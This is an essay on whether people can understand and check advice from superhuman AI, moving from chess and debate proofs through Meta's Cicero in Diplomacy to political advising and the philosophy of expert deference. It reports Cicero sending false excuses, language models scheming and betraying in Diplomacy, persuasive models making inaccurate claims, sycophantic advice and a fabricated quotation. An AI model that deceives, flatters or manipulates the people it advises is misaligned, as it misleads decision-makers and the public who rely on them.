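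Suppose Alice has divided the possible factors into 100 ranges, and exactly one of her 100 claims is false. Bob gives each claim a 1 per cent chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't know which it is either, so she will almost certainly pick a true claim. Bob's estimate for that claim is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. Bob has shown that her argument can't be trusted, even though he hasn't found the factor.

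Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, match a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. But the required computation grows very quickly with q, the number of smaller claims in each step. It contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten. They report no experiments.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if a chance of at most ε that each smaller claim is wrong leaves a chance of at most ρε that the conclusion is wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. (The first version of the proof had an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and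 corrected.)

If an argument is less stable than the rules require, Bob wins even when Alice is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't separate the true arguments of this kind from the false ones. Much of chess is unstable in this sense. A single reply can refute the claim that White wins whatever Black plays. With 35 possible replies, a 1 per cent doubt about each can add up to a 35 per cent doubt about the claim. The case for the king move would be more stable if it rested on several small advantages, because White could lose one of them and still have the better position.

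## What happens when advice involves negotiating with other people?

A chess engine can recommend moves without information about the opponent, because it calculates against the best reply, and any weaker reply only helps the player it is advising. An adviser helping a minister negotiate needs information about the other side, because the outcome depends on what particular people want, what they believe and whether they keep their word.

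The board game Diplomacy has this difficulty without most of the others that come with real politics. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for 34 territories called supply centres. A player who holds more than half of them wins, and the game involves no luck. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. They don't have to keep their promises. According to the rules summary in Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), each unit has a strength of 1 and each valid support from another unit adds 1, so a player often needs an ally's help to defeat an opponent.

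Like chess, the board game Diplomacy has fixed rules, a board everyone can see, and an agreed definition of winning. But a move may be good only if another player cooperates, and that player may have reasons to lie, as in politics.

Negotiation also changes what an AI can learn by playing against itself. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it can in principle learn a strategy that nobody can beat on average. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) points out that this guarantee disappears when players can cooperate. One earlier program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but played poorly in games with several people, because it hadn't learned what human allies expect. An adviser therefore has to consider the other players while choosing a move, since a move that is excellent with one group may be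 a blunder with another.

### How Cicero connects its plans to its messages

Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta that negotiates in ordinary English. One part plans moves and another writes messages. The two parts are linked by an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. If the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

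To choose an intent, Cicero first predicts what the others will do. A network trained on human games estimates each player's likely moves from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero. But people don't always do what they say, so Cicero also considers what would benefit them. It assumes that player i chooses a policy πᵢ (a probability for each possible set of moves) to maximise

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ·D(πᵢ‖τᵢ),

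where uᵢ is the player's expected result given everyone else's policies π₋ᵢ, τᵢ is the network's estimate of what a person would do after that conversation, and D measures how far πᵢ departs from it. If λ is large, the prediction stays close to what people usually do after such a conversation. If λ is small, Cicero expects the player to do whatever pays best, including breaking a promise.

Cicero then picks a good move for itself against these predictions. The intent also includes a move for the other player, and Cicero chooses the one that helps it most among those the player is reasonably likely to make. The language model writes several possible messages, and filters remove those that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would give away too much. Cicero recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message. Experts judged 93 per cent of its unfiltered messages consistent with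 its plan, against 83 per cent for a version that was given the board but not the intent.

In one example, Cicero is playing France and offers to end a costly fight with England:

- England agrees to leave the Channel if France pulls back its fleet. Cicero predicts that England will do so 85 per cent of the time, withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
- England refuses and says it can't trust France. Cicero predicts an attack about 90 per cent of the time, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh.
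- England agrees, but only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

The board is the same in all three cases. Only England's answer differs.

### Strong moves, weaker persuasion

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who didn't know it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, more than double its opponents' 12.4 per cent, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. The games didn't show whether its success came from its moves or its messages.

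*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games of Diplomacy in which people knew that some of the players were AIs. Copies of Cicero won 20 of them. That overstates Cicero's lead, since it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. The scores for each power are better evidence. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres when playing Austria, compared with 1.0 for people. Cicero and people did about equally well as Italy.

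Cicero's messages contributed much less. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, the researchers let some copies send normal messages, others only messages about moves, and others random messages from old games. The best type of message added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues counted persuasion as successful when the other player made a suggested move they hadn't planned. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent of its attempts.

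Cicero seemed to break its word less often than people did, although the program that detected broken promises was wrong in about half the cases it flagged. Cicero still made false excuses, according to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on it and is quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned something that would annoy another player, the filter blocked every honest message, so it sent nothing. The next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time, presumably because people in its training data had written that after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

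AI systems no longer need special training to play the full game of Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested general language models, which made promises, schemed and betrayed other players without being trained to. Larger models generally did better, though 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid. The models played only against other models, so the best evidence of superhuman play against people still comes from Cicero. The models tested are also old by now. In November 2026, Patel's *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* described newer ones playing Blood on the Clocktower, a game of secret teams. These models carried out elaborate conspiracies and uncovered each other's, but their long-term strategy was still limited.

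### Cicero as an adviser

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus. Pholus had a human player's view of the game and showed the moves and messages that Cicero would have chosen in that player's place. It updated its advice whenever the player sent a message.

In 12 games of Diplomacy, 41 people played and the AI Cicero filled the other seats. The novices came from university board-game clubs and had never played Diplomacy. The veterans came from the game's online and tournament communities. Each turn, the software randomly assigned each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

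| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates understate how much the players' moves had in common with the advice, because a player could reject a set of moves and still give some of the same orders. At the start of a turn, 80 per cent of the novices' planned orders matched the advice. By the end, after they had talked to the other players, this had fallen by about ten percentage points. Gu and colleagues conclude that the novices weren't following the advice blindly. The advice may also have gone out of date as the novices made new agreements.

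The researchers estimated how each kind of advice affected the number of supply centres a player gained or lost per turn, allowing for the player's experience, which power they played and the stage of the game. Players did best with advice on both moves and messages. Advice on moves alone had a slight positive effect, and advice on messages alone had a negative one. Having no advice lowered a player's result by about 0.05 centres a turn, which would add up to less than one centre over a typical fourteen-turn game.

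Gu and colleagues also report that novices with both kinds of advice reached the veterans' level and could sometimes beat them. In five games where novices received both, only one novice was eliminated, although three or four players usually are. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with. These results are promising but come from very few players. Because the kind of advice changed from turn to turn, the study has no comparison between novices who had help for a whole game and novices who had none.

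In the survey afterwards, many players called the suggested moves helpful. Veterans said the moves often matched their own and included "some interesting ideas". They also said the moves could be short-sighted in complicated positions and did not account for how allies work together. Players found the suggested messages useful for quick, simple communication but poor for specific plans. Pholus might advise a player who wanted an alliance to make hostile moves against the intended ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that its advice still served the goals Cicero would have had.

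Players saw the recommended orders and messages without any reasons, so they had to work out the purpose themselves. The study therefore shows that advice without reasons can help a weak player somewhat, but it did not test whether explanations would have helped more, as written descriptions did for the students solving chess puzzles. The combination of moves and messages may have worked best because it included part of an explanation. For example, a novice advised to move into Bulgaria and ask Turkey for support there can at least see whose help the move needs.

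### What the explanation has to add

One turn from the study shows what Pholus's advice was missing. A player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it because Russia had more units nearby. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested feigning ignorance, with replies such as "I thought you were lying". The player ignored this and asked Turkey, who had a unit next to Warsaw, to support the Italian unit there. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept Warsaw.

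Suppose that Russia was attacking with one unit and supporting it with another (the study doesn't give the numbers). Italy alone would lose by 2 to 1. Turkey's support makes it 2 to 2, and an attack fails unless it is stronger than the defence. An adviser who had recommended this plan could have explained it like this:

"Russia will probably attack Warsaw with two units, and you have only one there. Ask Turkey to support your unit. With that support, the attack will fail. Turkey should want to help, because if Russia retakes Warsaw, it will be free to turn south. The defense works only if Turkey promises support and keeps its promise. Russia can cancel the support by attacking the Turkish unit, so don't tell Russia about it. If Turkey avoids giving you a clear answer, expect to lose Warsaw and use your other units to protect what you already have."

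Like a good chess explanation, this one gives the move, the goal and what to do if things go wrong. It also has to state what Russia and Turkey will do, why Turkey would want to help and which promise the plan relies on. It has to advise secrecy because the plan depends on what Russia knows.

In Diplomacy, the novice can check the arithmetic on the board, but not the motives of the player controlling Turkey. In chess, if she doubts a claim about her opponent's reply, she can at least examine more moves. Here she would have to ask Turkey's player, who might lie.

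However, she may know something about Turkey that the adviser doesn't. She has been talking to that player for an hour, while Cicero modelled only how conversations affected the current turn's moves, not how they might affect a relationship over the whole game. If the explanation includes the adviser's predictions, she can correct them. In the fight between France and England, suppose that trusting England gains France one supply centre if England keeps its word and loses two if it doesn't. Trusting England is then worthwhile only if the chance of its keeping its word is above two thirds. At Cicero's estimate of 85 per cent, France gains 0.55 centres on average. If the listener thinks the chance is only 60 per cent, she should expect France to lose 0.2 centres on average and reject the advice, even if she accepts everything else the adviser has told her.

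Her own estimate may be no better. In the games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people marked 45 of their messages to other people as lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages but were right about only five, and guessing at random would have caught about three. A program might help. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes flagging proposals that are likely to be deceptive by using Cicero's estimates of what each outcome is worth.

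A program like Cicero could also state some of its real reasons more easily than a chess engine can. Its planner computes a probability for what each player will do, and its choice of move depends on those probabilities. Printing "85 per cent chance that England will withdraw" would accurately report that step, though it wouldn't explain why the networks produced that figure. Cicero itself couldn't put this into its messages. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents, which consist only of moves, limited its ability to explain its actions.

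Even a player who understands such a plan and believes in it may not want to follow it. Diplodocus, another Meta program, played the version of Diplomacy without conversation. As Germany, normally a land power, it built mainly fleets and left its border with France weak. According to Zijlstra, this was extremely effective, because most people playing France didn't see a German navy as a threat and so didn't attack. He suspects that experienced players, including himself, would do better on average by copying it. But he doesn't use the full opening, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

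In his explanation, the German opening depends on France not seeing the danger. A strategy like this may fail against an opponent who has heard why it works, whereas a chess move that wins by force still wins if the opponent has read the explanation.

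## What changes when the advice is political?

The Diplomacy opening that Zijlstra dislikes works only while the other players don't see what it is for. Much political strategy has the same weakness. A party leader who learns why a plan should work has to brief her staff, and one of them may tell a journalist. Politics also lacks Diplomacy's fixed board and agreed definition of winning, which limits how much even an honest explanation can help her.

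### What the club player has and a party leader lacks

| | Chess | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a move out first | An engine can play on from the position | No program reproduces a parliament and its voters |
| Repetitions | Thousands of games from one position | One vote, in conditions that won't return |
| Feedback | A result within hours | Results after months or years, with several possible causes |
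| Opponents | A reply weaker than the best one only helps the player | People may act against their own interests, or change course after reading the plan |
| Goal | Checkmate | Parties and voters disagree about it |
| The adviser's words | Affect how the player plays | May also affect what the leader and the public want |

In chess, the simplest way to verify a strategy is to have engines play it out many times and count the wins. Political plans can't be tested this way, because a leader can try only one plan, once. If one plan would succeed 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, it would take about 200 attempts at each for the difference to reach two standard errors.

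Even that one result can be hard to interpret. In Sweden's election of 13 September 2026, Magdalena Andersson's Social Democrats finished as the largest party, and the preliminary count gave her left-wing bloc 176 seats to the right's 173. *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power* (Cole, 2026) reports that Andersson then failed to form a government, and that on 30 November parliament confirmed her opponent Ulf Kristersson for a second term as prime minister. Her strategy, which had looked like a success in September, looked like a failure eleven weeks later. Nobody can rerun the campaign or the coalition talks to find out which was to blame.

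The biggest difference is that the goal is disputed. The king move's +0.80 is useful to the club player because she wants to win. A leader may want to pass a law, win the next election, hold her party together and keep a promise, and a plan that helps with one of these may hurt another. A persuasive explanation can also change which of these goals she cares about. If the AI adviser convinces her that the law was never very important, the plan can succeed by a standard the adviser supplied.

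### A leader who should let her own bill fail

Suppose a prime minister leads the larger of two parties in a coalition. Her bill to cap rent increases is popular and would protect 600,000 households. The smaller party will vote for it only with an amendment that limits the cap to existing leases, which would reduce the number of protected households to 200,000. It is December, there are local elections in March, and the parliament has two years left. An AI advises her to refuse the amendment, hold the vote and let the bill fail.

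A poor explanation might read:

"Letting the bill fail is the strongest long-term choice. Voters respect leaders who stand by their principles, and a tactical defeat now will improve your negotiating position later. You are right to be suspicious of the amendment. Leaders who were patient in similar situations have usually achieved more than those who settled early."

It is fluent and it agrees with her, but it doesn't contain a single claim that could turn out to be wrong by a particular date. A better one might read:

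"This advice assumes that you want to protect as many households as possible before the parliament ends, that starting to protect a household in June is as good as starting now, and that you can accept a bad month in the polls. If any of that is wrong, the advice may be wrong too."

"Your partner has said it will vote no without the amendment, so the bill will fail. The opposition will call you weak (95 per cent). Your partner will probably stay in the government (90 per cent), because it would lose seats in an early election. In March its city councillors face voters who want the cap. If your partner stays, there is a 55 per cent chance that it will accept the full bill in June.

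"You could accept the amendment, and the bill would very likely pass (90 per cent), but your partner would treat the matter as closed. You could postpone the vote, but your partner would never have to oppose the cap in public."

"The plan is failing if your partner opens talks with the opposition, if more than five of your own members criticise you publicly, or if none of your partner's city branches has asked for a new vote by the end of March. You can call off the vote until the morning it takes place, and bring the bill back in the next session. You can't undo the defeat, and tenants whose rents rise before June won't get that money back."

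The leader can redo the central calculation with these figures. Accepting the amendment protects 180,000 households on average (0.9 × 200,000). Letting the bill fail protects 297,000 (0.9 × 0.55 × 600,000), leaving aside any chance of getting the amended bill later. The plan is better as long as the partner's chance of accepting in June is above one in three.

But she may not agree that protection from June is as good as protection from now. If she counts months of protection instead of households, the amended bill gets 24 months and the full bill only 18, and the threshold rises to 44 per cent. Suppose she knows her partner well and puts the chance of its accepting at 40 per cent. She should then let the bill fail if she counts households, but take the amendment if she counts months. Learning more about her partner might change the 40 per cent, but she would still have to decide which to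 count.

| Part of the explanation | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The goal and the way of counting | The leader, who can say whether they are hers |
| The arithmetic, and whether the bill can come back next session | The leader |
| The early signs | The leader, as the weeks pass |
| The number of households under each version | An independent housing expert |
| The partner's losses in an early election | An independent pollster, roughly |
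| The 90 and 55 per cent | Nobody, from this case alone: experts can offer rival estimates, but a single outcome fits almost any probability |
| What would have happened with the amendment | Nobody, even afterwards |
| Whether these reasons produced the advice | Nobody, with current methods |

Nobody can check some parts, including the two probabilities the plan depends on. The explanation still helps her, because she can replace the adviser's 55 per cent with her own figure, as the Diplomacy player could with England's promise, and she has a date by which to look for trouble. The poor explanation gives her neither, though she might well find it just as convincing.

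### More persuasive and less accurate

Several large experiments have measured how well AI can change people's political opinions, and two of them also measured the accuracy of the AI's claims. In one of these, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. Most of them discussed one of 707 political issues with a model that had instructions to persuade them. The participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Another model rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

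Of eight instructions for how to persuade, the most effective was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and personal stories did less, and tailoring the message to the individual added less than a point. But the same instruction made the more persuasive models less accurate:

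| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

Other ways of making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When a second model chose the reply most likely to change the person's mind, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. With the most persuasive combination of methods, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

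The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Persuasion depended instead on the number of claims, and a model that produces many claims apparently gets more of them wrong. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is avoidable, since training the open models on successful past conversations made them about five points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

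*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI to human typing speed and message length did. Those limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

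A typical conversation contained 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check. The listeners didn't notice the errors either. The share of false claims had almost no relation to how strongly they felt that the other side had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned just as much when claims were false. Most of the effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but that would be little help to a leader who had to vote the next morning.

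An adviser may also get someone to act without changing her mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two studies, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Providing facts worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Signing a petition carries little risk, so these results may not apply to a decision that could end a career.

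These were all paid conversations in which the AI had the person's attention, and the effects can be far smaller in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. With some of them, it quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single open conversation about the policy. In terms of a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

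The hidden persuasion failed mainly because the chatbot had too few opportunities to attempt it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, the chatbot never mentioned the policy to 40 per cent of the users. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. This is reassuring about voters, but less so about a party leader who asks an AI what to do about her bill. She started the conversation and wants to hear an argument, so her situation is closer to the one in which persuasion worked.

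### What politicians already ask

Kristersson told a Swedish newspaper in August 2025 that he often used AI for a second opinion. His questions included "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" (Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*, quoting the Guardian, adds that he used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, and that his colleagues also used AI in their daily work. His spokesman said no sensitive information went into the tools. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned of overconfidence and objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT.

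Asking for the opposite view is sensible, and better than asking whether one is right. Other uses have gone worse. OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) records that Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, apologised the same month for a speech containing a quotation that ChatGPT had made up. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that Swedish members of parliament wrote around 300 motions with chatbots' help in a single session, without disclosing it. The researchers identified these with detection software, so the number is an estimate.

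Outsiders rarely learn what politicians ask chatbots or what they do with the answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes attempts to find out. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spent one or two hours a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, a magazine obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for more. These cases show that politicians consult AI, but not whether it makes their decisions better or worse.

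AlgorithmWatch also tested how chatbots respond to requests an official might make. In one test, a model had to draft replies to emails from two politicians who both asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. It told the office of a Social Democrat that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the office of the conservative Friedrich Merz that it favoured caution about regulation. It expressed medium confidence in both answers. Since both politicians had asked for an evidence-based answer, at least one of them got a poor one. The politician's name may not have caused the reversal, because the two emails also stated different worries. The tests were small, and in other cases similar changes made no difference.

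Larger studies also find that models tend to side with the listener. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people consulted a model about 30 kinds of decision, including whether to support public policies. In all 30, the model was more agreeable than disagreeable, and its advice leaned towards what the person was already inclined to do.

Egorov and Sonin's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026) analyses this with a mathematical model of an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and the listener's contentment. Listeners who don't realise this mistake flattery for information, and their beliefs about the facts drift towards their politics. Those who do realise it can discount the flattery, but they still learn less because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. For example, if the AI would have told the leader that her partner was likely to give in, whatever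 the evidence showed, she can't work out the evidence from that message even if she knows about the flattery.

As a remedy, Egorov and Sonin suggest varying the preferences and beliefs that a user states and seeing how the answer changes. The leader could have one aide ask about the rent bill as someone who hopes to accept the amendment, and another as an adviser to her coalition partner. If the 55 per cent becomes 30, she has learned that the adviser's answer depends on what users say about themselves, which she could not have learned from any explanation.

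This wouldn't catch a bias that is the same for every user. In the last week of Japan's election in February 2026, researchers asked five AI models which party various voters should support. Stanford FSI reports that the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. The researchers attribute this to the sources the models could access. A voter who read a model's reasons would have seen arguments about policy and had no reason to suspect that the recommendation depended on which sources the model could access.

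### When advisers change their minds

The good explanation includes signs that should make the leader change course in March. If the adviser then recommends taking the amendment after all, she may stop trusting the adviser. But she may also grow suspicious if the adviser repeats the same advice every week.

Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, tested both reactions in a laboratory with 262 students. A hidden pot held either three blue balls and two red ones or the reverse. In each round, an adviser drew three balls, putting each one back, and told a guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser then guessed which colour most of the balls in the pot were. The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds. Some advisers earned money when the guess was right, others whenever the guess was "blue", and others whenever it was "red". The guesser didn't know which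 kind of adviser they had.

A guesser with no other information should always follow the adviser's hint, because even an adviser who is probably biased may be honest, which makes the hint slightly informative. But in these conditions people followed it only about 75 per cent of the time. They were less likely to follow a hint that differed from the previous one, or one that the adviser had already given many times.

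Both suspicions have some basis. A biased adviser has no reason to change the hint, so a change suggests honesty, but it also means the evidence is close to balanced. A long run of identical hints could come from strong evidence or from bias. When the guessers knew the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer bothered them, but changes still did.

In some sessions a computer program gave the hints. Kamijo and colleagues report that people followed it more and that the dilemma became milder, and they suggest that algorithmic advice could help in controversial areas of policy. But the program raised the overall rate of following by about 6 percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was about 15 points among biased advisers, so the extra trust was largely misplaced. People also still penalised a possibly biased program for changing its hint. The researchers had told them exactly how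 the program worked, including that it made an error 10 per cent of the time, and nobody can give a party leader such a description of a language model.

A little independent evidence helped more reliably. Guessers who could draw one ball of their own in each round were better at rejecting wrong hints. The leader might get similar evidence by phoning one of her partner's city councillors.

### Does the public have to understand the reasons?

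So far the only listener has been the leader, but she decides on behalf of people who will ask her why the bill failed. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that she owes them an answer. Good results are not enough to justify power over other people. Those who hold it must also have the right to use it and follow proper procedures when they do. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether these conditions are met, so the powerful must explain how they make decisions, including how they use any computer systems that help them. On this view, "the AI recommended it" would not be an acceptable answer even if the AI was right.

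In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) discusses related demands in political philosophy. John Rawls required that the use of power be justifiable by reasons all citizens can access. David Estlund called it a fallacy to move from "you know better" to "you may rule". Rost argues that such theories assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, which would not be true of a superintelligent ruler and its human subjects.

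C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, thinks the demand for public reasons has a serious drawback. According to *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), experts often act for reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they have to justify themselves to everyone else, they can invent reasons for the public, which is dishonest, or take only actions whose reasons the public will understand, which wastes their expertise. Nguyen makes a similar point about communities whose members share an understanding that outsiders lack.

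The prime minister has the same problem as Kulveit's Go master, who would get weaker if he played only the moves he could justify. She can defend the amended bill in one sentence by saying that it protects 200,000 households. To defend letting the bill fail, she would have to explain her partner's fears about the city elections, and doing that publicly might ruin the plan. If she chooses only what she can defend in public, she takes the amendment, and by the adviser's estimate 117,000 fewer households get protection.

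Transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so Nguyen doesn't conclude that experts should work in secret. The public has to choose how much expertise to give up for protection against abuse. A superhuman AI adviser raises the stakes on both sides, because it may have more good reasons that nobody else can follow, and secrecy gives it more room to do harm if its aims are bad.

One could reply on Lazar's behalf that citizens need to judge whether the leader has used her power properly, and that they can do this without following every step of her reasoning. She could state in public what she was trying to achieve, how she weighed tenants protected now against tenants protected later, and that an AI advised her. A cross-party committee could read the rest in confidence, and she could publish it after June. This would keep the plan from her partner for as long as secrecy mattered. It would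 also let ordinary citizens see the value judgement, which they can assess as well as any expert. However, the committee couldn't verify the 55 per cent any better than she could.

Another reply is that democracies already hand decisions to bodies whose reasoning most people can't follow, such as central banks. Rost answers that this works because a legislature can monitor such a body, assess its performance and take its powers back. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people can have good reason to obey an authority they don't understand if obeying it helps them do what they already have reason to do. But they need to be able to assess how well it has done, which becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. Philip Pettit argues that even a kind ruler dominates people who can't effectively contest the ruler's decisions. Rost thinks that better institutions could solve some of these problems,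 but that the problems of public reasons and domination need new theory.

An adviser has no formal power, and the prime minister can always reject the advice, so these objections apply only partly to her situation. They apply more fully if rejecting the advice becomes too damaging for her.

### Handing over the decision

That might happen without anyone passing a law. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines AI advisers that have proved so reliable that everyone knows their advice is the best available. During the COVID-19 pandemic, such an adviser could have recommended spending far more on vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Politicians could have cited the advice to deflect blame if the money was wasted, and would have looked much worse if they had ignored it and things had gone wrong. Shulman sees this pressure as a benefit.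 Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, is also hopeful, and thinks trusted advisers could help governments agree on how to avoid disasters. But Goldhaber also lists doubts, including flattery, the difficulty of confirming that advice is wise, and a slippery slope towards humans no longer really making the decisions.

Both possibilities come from the same mechanism. If voters will punish a leader for rejecting the AI's advice, she has little choice but to follow it, whether or not she understands it. This pressure is most attractive when everyone shares the goal, such as getting a vaccine quickly. With the rent bill, it would also impose the adviser's way of counting tenants.

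Most people seem to want AI to stay in an advisory role. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using it as a tool but strongly against handing it democratic decisions. But *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent approved of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. In the Japanese city of Tama, a candidate campaigning as an "AI mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 and only 516 four years later.

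In November 2026 the question became a public dispute among AI companies. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to give superintelligent AI decision-making power, and believed that in many cases humanity should. The article also drew on earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Without naming Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

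Amodei called the Axios report's suggestion about his views "absurd", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it carry out a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern society. Axios stood by its story. All of these people run or work for competing companies, so their statements are weak evidence of what any of them will do.

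Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can see whether she has arrived, but it is harder to apply to the rent bill. Predicting how the coalition partner will react looks like a task, and an AI may do it better than any human strategist. Deciding whether tenants who need help this winter should wait so that more people get help in June is part of governing. The good explanation states that decision in its first sentence, where the prime minister can reject it, whereas in the poor one the adviser has already made it for her.

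## When is it reasonable to follow advice one does not understand?

The prime minister with the rent bill has to decide before the vote, and nobody can check the adviser's 55 per cent figure for her. She may still have good reason to act on it. People often rely on doctors and engineers whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and philosophers have tried to work out when this is rational rather than blind trust.

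### Reasons at second hand

The best-known defence of such reliance is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose an expert has good reasons to believe something, and a layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert does. According to Hardwig, the layperson then has good reasons to believe it too, even if she could never do the research or understand its results. Her reasons are unusual because they add nothing to the evidence for the claim. If she learns that her doctor has read the studies on smoking, she has reason to think he knows what he is talking about, but the case that smoking causes cancer is no stronger. Hardwig argues that if such reasons didn't count as good ones, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which he finds absurd.

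Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. No one person could have done the experiment.

Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself can be irrational. A layperson may raise an objection, but only the expert can judge whether it is good, and the layperson may have to accept that it isn't, even if it still seems good to her. The club player who still likes her capture is in this position with Stockfish.

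Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying, or covering for colleagues. If experts disagree and she can't rank them, she has to suspend judgement or choose on some basis that isn't rational. He adds that an expert's bias matters less to other experts, because they can test the arguments for themselves. This protection against bias is weaker with a superhuman AI, since no human is its peer.

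### Goldman's five sources

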